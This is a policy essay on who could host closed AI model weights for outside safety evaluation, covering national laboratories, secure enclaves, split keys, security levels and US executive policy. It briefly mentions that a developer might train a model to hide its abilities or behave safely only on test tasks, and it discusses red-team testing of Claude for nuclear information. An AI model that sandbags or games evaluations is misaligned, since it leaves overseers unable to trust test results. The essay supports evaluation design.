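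Despite the name changes, CAISI still does largely the same work, according to Tom's Hardware: it tests models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. That continuity should reassure a developer considering a test of a few weeks. But a permanent research enclave would have to last through several elections, and CAISI does not yet have permanent legal standing.

Its leadership has also been unstable. In 2026 Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the post. The same thing could happen to a technical expert whom developers trusted with their weights.

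Anthropic has a more specific reason to worry. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk because it refused to relax its model's restrictions on autonomous weapons, and by May the two were in court. A government with a readable copy of Claude's weights could remove those restrictions itself. Anthropic still renegotiated its agreement with CAISI during the dispute, so it was evidently able to treat the testers separately from the Pentagon, but it might be more cautious about handing over its weights.

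Governments also want their AI industries to succeed. NIST says CAISI's scientists are there "to protect American AI innovations", and the May announcement describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government. TIME pointed out that British ministers have a reason not to antagonise companies that could expand the local AI industry or withdraw from it. Neither government has a commercial stake like Amazon's, but a minister who hopes OpenAI will build a data centre might not welcome a harsh report about the company's latest model.

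Parliament or Congress could reduce these risks by giving the institute a purpose defined in law, the right to publish and a director with a fixed term. The law could also forbid the institute to use the weights for anything but evaluation. Developers would trust that rule more if other government departments could not access the enclave.

### When the tester advises the regulator

AISI cannot currently punish developers who invite it in, but that may change. It has been working on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that could trigger stricter rules. A developer that gives an institute its weights might therefore be supplying evidence for a ban on its own product.

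The parliamentary committee proposes separating the two jobs. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would provide technical evidence, and a new regulator would have the power to pause training or block a release. Developers could then keep talking to AISI's scientists without dealing with an enforcement officer at the same time. But the separation would be incomplete, because a developer would care little which office issued an order based on AISI's findings.

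OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and that this work should strengthen CAISI. OpenAI has a practical reason to want this, since it would rather deal with one national regime than a different one in each state. Even so, its position suggests that developers' fear of regulators need not rule out a government institute, at least in a developer's own country.

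The present arrangement also has a cost. Irving told TIME that AISI wants to preserve its relationships with the companies and that this is hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". TIME found that AISI often kept back its results, and did not disclose whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. It has become more open in some cases. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, carried an opinion piece pointing out that AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos within a week. A custodian that could demand access would depend less on goodwill and could afford to publish more, although developers would probably volunteer less. (Freedom-of-information law adds a complication, since it can apply to what a public body holds.)

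### One facility for many governments

If every government with a safety institute asked for its own copy of the weights, developers would refuse for the reason they gave Britain. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a possible alternative, though for research rather than inspection. Its "AI Safety Project" would bring leading researchers together at one institution with plenty of computing power and engineers. The project would be modelled on CERN (the European particle physics laboratory) and ITER (the international fusion project), and developers would provide advanced models by agreement. Governments need not run it, and Ho and colleagues expect its first members to include the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups.

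A shared facility would mean one building to guard rather than a dozen. It would also be harder for any single government to redirect or close, and it would give researchers from smaller countries access that their own governments could not negotiate.

Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, acknowledge that participants might illegally copy the weights, clone the model by collecting its outputs, or learn enough about its architecture and training to build their own. Companies might therefore refuse to provide adequate access, and if they did provide it, dangerous technology might spread. An international staff increases these risks because each member government could pressure its own nationals.

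They suggest restricting membership, keeping information in separate compartments, limiting what each researcher can do with a model and reviewing work internally. They also propose matching access to the research. People who design tests could work through an interface, while those who study a model's internals would need the weights and architecture, though perhaps not those of the latest and most sensitive model.

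Using older models is a sensible compromise for basic research. A method for reading activations that works on last year's model has a fair chance of working on this year's, and a leak of the older model's weights would do less harm. But evaluators deciding whether a new model is safe to release have to examine that model itself. Ho and colleagues also doubt whether safety researchers should leave the companies, since they may learn more by working close to where models are built. They suggest joint appointments, which would bring back some of the conflicts of interest that a public facility is supposed to avoid.

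International politics has not favoured the idea. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme" in September 2026, and the US government temporarily restricted AISI even though Britain is one of its closest allies. Burnham's offer to share AISI's expertise with other countries is more modest and more likely to happen. Other governments could send test questions or staff to London while the weights stayed with the developers, and Britain could add an enclave later if the US government and the companies agreed.

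## The case for a national laboratory, and what national security requires of any host

A safety institute that wanted to store closed weights would need guards, vetted staff and a large computer cut off from the internet. America's three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) already have them. They are among the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories and work for its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Los Alamos also has a copy of a closed OpenAI model, and no safety institute has announced having one.

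### Guards, clearances and secret knowledge

An enclave's encryption works best against software attacks, so the host also needs a building that keeps physical attackers away from the machines. A weapons laboratory does this about as well as any site can. Los Alamos is fenced and sits on a remote mesa in New Mexico, and its computers have no connection to the wider internet. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, based on a visit in January 2026, describes nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it on magnetic tapes rather than on a network.

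Los Alamos has the computing power too. Its supercomputer Venado has 2,560 Nvidia GH200 processors (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), the same kind that Britain's Isambard-AI uses. If they also have the same memory, a model with a trillion weights would take up about one per cent of Venado.

A national weapons laboratory has classified knowledge that other hosts can't easily acquire. To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, testers have to know the right answers, which are classified, and American law lets them discuss those answers only with cleared people in approved places. If the model answers correctly, the transcript also contains classified information and can't stay in the developer's ordinary logs. A weapons laboratory has staff who can grade the answers and approved places to store the transcripts.

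Outsiders can't do this marking themselves. Siva Rajamanickam, who leads an AI project at Sandia, said that commercial models often do badly on the laboratories' questions because they have had no access to the laboratories' data, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. That is mildly reassuring about what the models know, but only someone with the data can tell when the models' answers improve.

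The government can approve sites other than a laboratory for classified work, so such a test could lawfully take place elsewhere. When the NNSA tested Anthropic's models, Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon's cloud business. A cloud provider can supply an approved machine, but it still needs nuclear experts from outside the company.

The three laboratories also have some experience sharing weights. In a pilot project, they trained one model together without pooling their secret data. Each laboratory trained a copy on its own data, and software averaged the three sets of weights and sent the result back for another round. One memorandum between the laboratories covered all the transfers, but they have the same government sponsor and so have far less to disagree about than a developer and an evaluator would.

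### The briefcases at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado. In May, according to Vox, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards, carrying the weights of the model o3 in locked metal briefcases. The weights were carried by hand, so hackers could not intercept them on a network.

The model's users are scientists at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. At first they used it for many kinds of research. By August 2025 Venado was on a classified network, and Los Alamos listed plutonium ageing and safeguards against biological threats among the new research subjects. Scientists there also simulate how nuclear weapons would behave under stress, because the United States no longer detonates them in tests.

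The laboratory's announcement does not mention outside evaluators. The closest equivalent is a group of OpenAI's own researchers with security clearances, who were to review proposed uses and advise on AI safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Having the weights on site also does not seem to have led to white-box research. The scientists type questions at their desks, much as the public does with ChatGPT.

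Venado shows that a leading developer will give a government a copy of a closed model, which OpenAI and others had refused to consider when British officials asked in 2023. But the laboratory wanted to use the model, whereas the British officials wanted to look for faults, and a company has commercial reasons to accept a prestigious user that don't apply to a tester.

Outside evaluators would also have to compete for time on Venado. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised how quickly people became dependent on the model. Moving Venado to the secure network cut off several ongoing research projects, and the same could happen to an evaluation if the laboratory's priorities changed. Los Alamos planned two more AI supercomputers for the summer of 2026, one for weapons research and the other, called Vision, for less secret science. Vision would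 be better suited to an enclave that admits people without clearances.

### The nuclear tests of Claude

Anthropic began working with the NNSA in April 2024. Government specialists tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

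After a year of these tests, Anthropic and the NNSA began to develop safeguards together. They built a classifier, a program that separates harmful conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic has deployed it on real conversations with Claude and says early data suggest it works well. The company also promised to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

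This is better evidence for a government role in testing than Venado is. Experts who could not publish what they knew still helped build a tool that works outside the secure environment. However, the testers were NNSA staff, and Anthropic does not mention any outside evaluators. The only public evidence of how well the classifier performs comes from Anthropic. The tests also don't show that weights need to move into a laboratory, because specialists can attack a model with prompts on any machine approved for classified information.

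### A bill that names the weights

Both arrangements depended on the developer's consent. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to take part in a new Department of Energy evaluation programme before deploying the most advanced AI systems. The department could demand a system's code, training data and weights. A developer that deployed a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

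The American bill is much clearer about weights than Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, which lets the Commission request access to a model but does not mention weights. The bill would give the department a legal claim to the weights, and the department's laboratories would be the obvious place to keep them. Outside evaluators would gain less, because the right to demand material would belong to the department, and they would still need its permission to work on anything it collected.

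The bill seems unlikely to pass. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described compulsory testing as something Congress might consider, so the bill had not become law by then. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Executive Order 14409

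The Trump administration has chosen a voluntary system and given the leading technical role to an intelligence agency. On 2 June 2026 the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told several departments to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret American networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

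The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

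The Federal Register text covers access but leaves open whether the government would ever hold weights and whose machines it would use to run the tests. It makes access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and permitted use. A contract with an enclave's custodian would need rules on nearly the same subjects.

The order makes little use of the national laboratories. Its section on testing names the Treasury, the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Commerce, but not the Department of Energy, and it covers cyber capabilities rather than nuclear or biological ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum three days later gave the energy secretary a smaller role. The department is to work with the NSA and other agencies to help companies make their data centres more secure.

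The Congressional Research Service also points out that the review will have gaps if important developers decline to take part or if the government has too little time to find a model's dangers. It adds that attackers will have a reason to target federal systems if sensitive details about many companies' models accumulate there.

### Critics of the secret framework

The framework was due by 1 August 2026. The White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

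In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that secrecy defeats the purpose of an evaluation, which is to give the public a second opinion on the developer's claims. If the criteria are secret, people can suspect that a model passed because of its maker's political connections, or failed for lack of them. Londoño accepts that the government should hide details that would help a cyberattacker, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model.

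The division he wants has a precedent. For decades, American officials have published thresholds for export controls, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, while keeping secret how they make their assessments. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests doing the same for AI, so that developers would know whether they face a review without learning the test questions. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly called for verifiable evidence rather than trust in institutions.

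The administration's public answers have been general. In June a White House official told CNN that the administration was working with the leading developers on "shared approaches" (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). A Semafor columnist offered a fuller defence in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. He argued that nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, so the government has no real safety test to hide. In his view, the framework's practical use is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

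This is a reasonable defence of secrecy, but it weakens the framework as a way to reassure the public. If the review exists to give the government a head start, the public learns very little from a pass, and outside evaluators have as much work to do as before. The critics' compromise seems better. Publishing the threshold would do the NSA little harm, since developers have to learn whether their models are covered anyway.

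### RAND's five security levels

National security also requires a host to keep the weights from foreign governments. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, sets out the usual scale, which grades defences by the attackers they can stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 2 stops professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 stops criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Level 4 stops most operations by the world's leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 stops even the thefts those agencies make a top priority.

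Developers were far from level 5, the top security level, in May 2025, according to Thiergart (2025), in *Security*. Lisa Thiergart helps lead a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want to make level 5 possible. Her informal guess was that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. Companies have had time to improve since then.

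Level 5 may require a developer to cut its systems off from outside networks and make them far simpler, because every extra component gives an attacker another way in. Thiergart asked whether a model could still answer questions under those conditions. Venado partly answers this, because scientists there use a closed model on an isolated network hundreds of miles from OpenAI's offices. But level 5 also covers staff, suppliers and physical attack.

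No public body has graded all five possible hosts on this scale, so the grades in the table are judgements. They assume that each host can read the weights.

| Host | What its copy adds to the risk | Defence against a state-backed thief | Who may be shut out | Use by the host's government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nothing | Probably below level 5 | Foreigners, if the government orders it | Only with the developer's help |
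| Commercial cloud | Little for a model it already serves, more for an unreleased one | Experienced staff, but a large and complicated system | The same | Only with the cloud's help |
| Nonprofit | A new copy, often in a weaker place | Weak, unless it rents a secure site | The same | Only with the nonprofit's help |
| Safety institute | A new copy | Unproven | Uncleared people, for secret tests | Possible unless the law forbids it |
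| National laboratory | A new copy and a journey | The best guarded building | Nearly everyone without a clearance, if the network is classified | Already the purpose at Los Alamos |

### What a second copy adds

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a second host always adds some risk, but how much depends on how well that host guards its copy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the developer has a 10 per cent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year and a national laboratory has a 2 per cent chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 11.8 per cent. If the second host is instead a poorly defended nonprofit with a 30 per cent chance of theft, the combined chance rises to 37 per cent. The objection that "a second copy is a second target" is therefore much weaker against a well-defended laboratory than against a poorly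 defended nonprofit.

Los Alamos is already a target for every serious intelligence service because of its nuclear secrets. Its guards are therefore used to skilled opponents, and hosting the weights would attract few new attackers. But a spy who got in for the nuclear secrets could also look for the weights.

Isolation does little to stop theft by insiders. Edward Snowden had a security clearance when he copied many secret files from the NSA in 2013. Companies have the same problem, and Thiergart cites a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip designs. The laboratory's advantage over a company is therefore larger against remote hackers than against dishonest employees.

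### Secure rooms on the intelligence model

Other hosts can copy part of what a laboratory does. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose that auditors work on weights in secure rooms like the sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs) where intelligence agencies read secret papers. Auditors hand in their phones and belongings at the door but can work freely inside. The walls block sound and radio signals, staff search regularly for hidden devices, and armed guards watch the entrance.

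Volkov and colleagues give two early leaks as examples. In January 2024, a model by the French developer Mistral leaked through an employee of a company that had received a copy. Meta's first LLaMA model appeared on an internet forum a week after Meta announced a gradual release to researchers. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that neither leak came from an audit, but an auditor with a copy could leak it in the same way. They fear that developers will respond to this risk by only letting auditors prompt the model, which is too little access for a good audit.

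A secure room protects weights well because the weights are so large. A trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, so a visitor copying it from a screen, 3,000 characters at a time, would need nearly 700 million screenfuls. Volkov and colleagues also describe a cheaper version, a locked-down laptop with no ports that connects to the developer's machines and gives the auditor only what appears on the screen.

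Neither method protects ideas nearly as well. An important trick for training a model may fit into a few lines of code, as Thiergart points out, and a visitor could remember it. Anthropic therefore has a sensible reason to hide its architecture even from trusted evaluators on its own premises. An enclave would need to keep phones out of the room and also use software that keeps such details off the screen.

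Because weights are company secrets rather than state secrets, a developer could let an uncleared evaluator into a room of this kind after an ordinary background check. Volkov and colleagues suggest placing rooms near AI companies and at universities, some of which already have one, and hope this would give academics access to advanced models. They give no firm estimate of how much the inconvenience would slow people down, mentioning anything from 20 per cent to a factor of ten. At the upper end, a two-week study would take 20 weeks, which would deter most academics.

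### Who cannot get in

The United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, but a high proportion of the AI industry's technical staff are foreign. Thiergart considers the clearance process too slow for the industry, and she doubts that leading engineers would move to a site in the desert.

Evaluators have the same difficulties. Their field is small and international, and a classified network would exclude much of it. An American who applied for a clearance at the start of a four-month evaluation might still be waiting when it ended. Evaluators who did get in would also need the government's permission to take their results out, so they would lose the freedom to publish that METR won at Anthropic. A laboratory could avoid most of these problems by keeping the enclave on an unclassified machine, but then it could not use its classified nuclear knowledge in the tests.

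Nationality can matter at other hosts as well. On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary used export controls to order Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy. A foreign evaluator working in Anthropic's offices would also have lost access.

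Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a memo that Gold cites from The Information. Under that arrangement, an evaluator needs approval from the government as well as the developer, whoever hosts the model.

### A host that wants to use the model

A national laboratory is unusual among the possible hosts because it has its own uses for the model. The danger is that a government might receive weights for testing and then use them for something else. There was no deception at Los Alamos National Laboratory. OpenAI knew from the start that the work would serve national security, and the laboratory announced in January 2025 that Venado would move to a classified network.

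American officials have shown that they want powerful models with fewer restrictions. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). The June memorandum directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, the Congressional Research Service reports. Evaluators often need a version of the model without its safeguards, and national security staff might find that version the most convenient too.

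OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon suggests that the company sees the danger. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, keeps control of the safety software around them, and says it does not provide versions without safeguards. OpenAI argues that this makes its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons easier to enforce, because it can run and update its own filters. It also keeps security-cleared engineers and safety researchers involved.

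The developer loses much of that control when a copy runs on an isolated network. OpenAI can't update a filter on Venado from California or see what people ask the model there, so it has to rely on its contract and its cleared staff. Hardware could help if the enclave ran only programs the developer had approved. But the developer's key service could not reach the machine, so the developer would need a trusted person on site to check the attestation and release the key.

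The risk is smaller when a company or nonprofit holds the weights, since officials would have to ask for them or use legal powers that a court could review. Some risk remains, because the government can put pressure on any host within its territory. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how far officials may go, and that a developer can still refuse them while it controls the weights.

### What allied governments lose

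When one government controls access to the leading models, its allies depend on its judgement and mood. They can lose a model overnight, as they did in June. The US government had a similar effect on testing when it asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's AISI, a request it soon reversed.

Executive Order 14409 increases the dependence. It gives the American government the first look at a covered model and allows it to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but guarantees allied governments nothing. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, whose powers to examine models are set out in a published law. Developers can read there what the Commission may ask for, but French officials have no way to find out what level of ability leads the NSA to restrict a model.

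American officials reply that the policy is compatible with their alliances. For *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, Combs (2026) asked the State Department whether the restrictions contradicted Pax Silica, its coalition on AI with friendly countries. A representative answered that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". There is a fair security argument for the policy, because if a dozen allies each received a copy of the weights, the weights would be only as secure as the least careful ally kept them.

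But allies also have secret test questions, and AISI kept its own off the companies' servers in its early evaluations. An American laboratory could host an enclave on its site that kept the weights in the United States and AISI's questions encrypted. AISI would then have to trust attestation from a machine in a foreign weapons laboratory that AISI's engineers might not be allowed to visit.

RUSI expects restrictions to push other countries towards models that anyone can download, including Chinese ones, or towards building their own. British companies led by defence contractors such as BAE Systems have announced plans for a "fully sovereign" model. AISI could examine the weights of a British model without asking Washington, but it would still need American consent to examine the American models that people in Britain already use.

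## Whether splitting the roles makes the location unimportant

AISI's engineers might not need to visit an American laboratory if the hardware there could prove remotely that nobody on site could read their questions. More generally, if an enclave hides its contents from the building's owner, and other organisations control the software and the keys, it may hardly matter who the owner is.

### The case for ignoring the building

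The claim rests on three protections. Encrypted memory hides the weights and the test questions from the host, attestation shows both sides which software is running, and no single party can unlock the weights or run a program on its own.

Trask and colleagues point out that the owner of a computer can cheat a customer by looking at the customer's data, or by running a different program from the one requested and sending back false results. An enclave makes both very hard unless the chip's manufacturer helps the owner. Part of the chip's software is secret, so users have to trust the manufacturer about that part. But every chip of the same type runs the same software, so a host can't use it to single out one evaluator.

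An old puzzle shows how this protects two parties from each other as well as from the host. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with an open-source program that accepts two balances, names the richer person, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the attestation before sending their balances. It makes no difference which millionaire started the enclave or where the computer is.

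*TRUCE* (2024) contrasts this with the older solution, in which both sides must trust a third party that receives the model and the test unencrypted. *Attestable Audits* (2025) extends the idea to the public. In its prototype, built on Amazon's enclaves, the hardware signs the results, and the auditor and developer publish them in a register where users can check that a model passed. The design treats the infrastructure as untrusted.

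*Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes a similar division for medical records at the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. In this design, the centre supplies only the basic infrastructure. The institution that owns the data runs all the software and alone holds the encryption keys, so the centre's staff can't read anything. A developer could use the same arrangement to put weights on a public supercomputer. This would protect the weights from the host, but the developer would run all the software, so an evaluator would still need attestation to keep its questions from the developer.

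### What two signatures control

One meaning of "two signatures" is that both sides must approve code, as in both the 2024 trial with GPT-2 and the Gemini evaluations. This rule lets either side veto a program, but it doesn't determine who holds the key to the weights.

The second is a split key. Suppose Halden, the imaginary developer from the opening example, has encrypted its weights with a key K, a string of 256 ones and zeros. It generates a random string R of the same length, gives R to a nonprofit, and keeps K ⊕ R. (⊕ means comparing two strings digit by digit and writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ.) Either part alone is a random string that reveals nothing about K. The enclave combines the two parts to get (K ⊕ R) ⊕ R = K, because comparing anything with R twice cancels out.

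This stops a host or a thief who obtains one part from opening the enclave's copy of the weights. But Halden still has the original and can run the model elsewhere. Ferry Lane, the imaginary evaluator, therefore needs a separate key for its questions, and it releases that key only after checking the attestation.

More than two organisations can share a key. If there are *n* holders and any *k* of them can unlock the weights, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 holders to block access. If two holders must both agree, either can block a test. If any two of three holders are enough, no single holder can block a test, but the two holders other than Halden could unlock its weights without its agreement. A developer would almost certainly refuse that arrangement unless a law required it. As long as Halden's agreement is necessary, Halden can veto every test, wherever the machine is. Splitting the key is therefore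 much better at preventing unauthorised use than at preventing obstruction.

### Three layouts and whom each side trusts

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes three deployment layouts that distribute trust differently, to persuade as many developers as possible to take part. This is a reason to doubt the strongest version of the claim, that hardware makes the host irrelevant, because if it did, one layout would be enough.

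The table applies the idea to Halden and Ferry Lane. Its layouts are illustrations based on the custodians discussed so far, not the paper's own three.

| Layout | Host | Operator | Key-holders | Whom Halden must trust | Whom Ferry Lane must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's site | Halden | Nonprofit | Halden and the nonprofit | The nonprofit | The nonprofit, the chipmaker, and Halden not to tamper with the machines |
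| Independent cloud | A cloud company with no stake in Halden | Nonprofit | Halden and the nonprofit | The nonprofit, the chipmaker and the cloud company | The same three |
| Public site | National laboratory | Safety institute | Halden and the institute | The institute, the chipmaker and the laboratory's government | The same three |

The first layout is the easiest for Halden to accept, because the weights stay on its premises. But Halden is also the company under test, and it has physical access to the machine that holds the questions. Splitting the roles works best in the second layout, because nobody in the building has an obvious reason to attack either side. In the third, Halden takes more of the risk, because a government that wants the model for itself would have the machine on its premises.

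Location matters less with an enclave than without one, but it still matters whether the host has a motive to favor one side. Splitting the software and testing roles further would have done little to help Gemini's evaluators, because Google was both developer and host.

An earlier proposal, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025), relied less on hardware and combined technical, physical and legal safeguards. Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site evaluation but considered it unfeasible at the time. Some on-site work has since become possible, such as that of METR's team at Anthropic, although it isn't clear that the team can read the weights. Legal safeguards are useful because a contract can cover things a chip can't, such as how much notice a host must give before switching off a machine.

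Tlaie has since worked on an enclave design at the think tank Pour Demain. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, it lets the evaluator record activations, steer the model, calculate how a change to the input would affect the output, and see which specialised parts of the model handle each input. Separate controls restrict and monitor what leaves the enclave. The evaluator can do much more than prompt the model, but only through a fixed list of operations, without unrestricted access to the weights.

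### Whose secrets the layouts protect

Developers' secrets have received more attention than evaluators' secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that current methods handle both badly and serve evaluators worse than developers.

They define the problem with sets. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. There is a privacy problem if the two overlap (P_M ∩ R_E is not empty). The problem is mutual if the owner also requires something that the evaluator wants to hide (P_E ∩ R_M is not empty either). Halden and Ferry Lane have a mutual problem because Ferry Lane needs activations, which could reveal parts of the model, and Halden needs to know what Ferry Lane's code does, which could reveal the test.

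"Information" here includes assurances. For example, an evaluator may need to know that the developer has not seen its questions, and the developer's promise is weak evidence of that.

The developer's private information includes the weights, the architecture, training methods and data, the exact version of the model, the procedure for generating answers and the details of the safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better architectures, halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. A competitor that learned a new architecture could therefore save a lot of money without stealing the weights.

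The evaluator has fewer secrets to protect. It wants to hide its questions, and perhaps its methods and scoring, because a developer that knows how a test is scored can build a model to score well on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) mentions a worse possibility, that a developer might train a model to hide its abilities, or to behave safely, specifically on the test tasks.

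Evaluators have already changed how they test to keep their questions secret. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The organisers tested OpenAI's model o3 only on a "semi-private" set and withheld the fully private one, because OpenAI operated the interface and would have received the questions.

An independent cloud best protects the evaluator's questions from the developer, because the developer has neither the machine nor the evaluator's key. A government site can also protect them if the evaluator trusts that government. An enclave on the developer's site protects the questions from an engineer browsing logs, which is probably how most leaks would happen, but gives weaker protection against a developer willing to tamper with the hardware.

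### Research that changes as it goes along

Attestation works best when everyone knows in advance what the machine will do. *INTCC* (2026), a design for interactive work in enclaves, points out that the attested program is usually fixed, whereas an interactive user can issue new commands after launch. White-box research is often interactive. A researcher notices a pattern in some activations and writes a new program to investigate it. The report that the chip signed at launch doesn't show what that new program does.

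The two sides could approve each new program separately, but even the short computation in the 2024 trial took nearly half an hour to agree on and run. A researcher who tries 40 ideas in a week would spend much of it waiting. Alternatively, the two sides could agree on a list of safe operations in advance, log every command and review the log later. *INTCC* warns that an auditor who can read the full log could steal the methods of the person being audited. If Halden reviews Ferry Lane's log, Ferry Lane loses the secrecy that the enclave was supposed to provide, so a third organisation should probably review the log instead.

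*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* handles the problem with a standard interface for the model's internal signals and a controlled exit that limits how much information evaluators can extract. Somebody has to set that limit, and a rough calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 activations per token (a word or part of a word). At two bytes per activation, one token yields 2 megabytes. If Ferry Lane's 3,000 prompts average 200 tokens each, the full record is 1.2 terabytes, more than half the size of a trillion-weight model.

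A size limit low enough to stop the weights from leaving the enclave would therefore also stop Ferry Lane from taking out its raw data. It would have to do its analysis inside the enclave and leave with summaries, such as how often the pattern for "this is a test" appeared. This works for questions Ferry Lane has already thought of, but in open-ended research, whoever sets the limit and checks the summaries has considerable influence over what the researchers can later prove.

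### What the owner of the building keeps

Whoever launches the enclave can still switch it off, and a badly timed shutdown can do a lot of damage. If Ferry Lane has a week to test Halden's model before its release, a two-day outage takes away more than a quarter of the testing time. The owner of the machines also decides when they are available and when they need maintenance. Splitting the keys doesn't prevent any of this, because none of it requires reading the data.

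The risk from physical access is harder to judge. According to Trask and colleagues, a host that inspected the memory or hard disk would find only encrypted data. But the host could still tamper with the processor or infer secrets from how long its operations take.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes secure outside evaluation as nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but expresses doubt that existing hardware is secure enough for countries to check on each other. Governments have more to gain from cheating than a cloud company does, so the same chip may be secure enough for an audit in a commercial data centre but not in a rival country's laboratory. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses possible improvements, including a separate security component outside the AI chip and chips that can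 run programs only in protected mode. These would reduce how much users have to take on trust.

A host also does routine work that the other protections depend on. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026), a framework for testing AI under a regulator's supervision, includes a log that shows whether anyone has altered it. The assurance this log provides still depends partly on where it is installed, because it needs accurate clocks, reliable storage and someone to keep the published fingerprint that others check it against. The wider system needs software updates, monitoring, separate networks and safe storage for passwords. An outside operator can take over some of these jobs, but it then needs more staff and must be present more often.

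Hurel and colleagues provide the most systematic ratings of the risks from each type of access. Their matrix, published by RUSI with Google's support, draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It rates a risk as high when a type of access is a primary means of attack, medium when it makes the attack meaningfully easier, and low when it contributes only indirectly. The table compares the ratings for access to the computing infrastructure, which an operator has, with those for access to the model itself. A dash means the matrix gives no rating.

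| Risk | Reading the model's internals | Changing the model's internals | Computing infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | High | Medium | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Medium | – | Low |
| Tampering with the model | – | High | Medium |
| Getting round safeguards | Medium | High | Low |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | High | Medium | Medium |
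| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | High |
| Access that continues after it should end | – | High | High |

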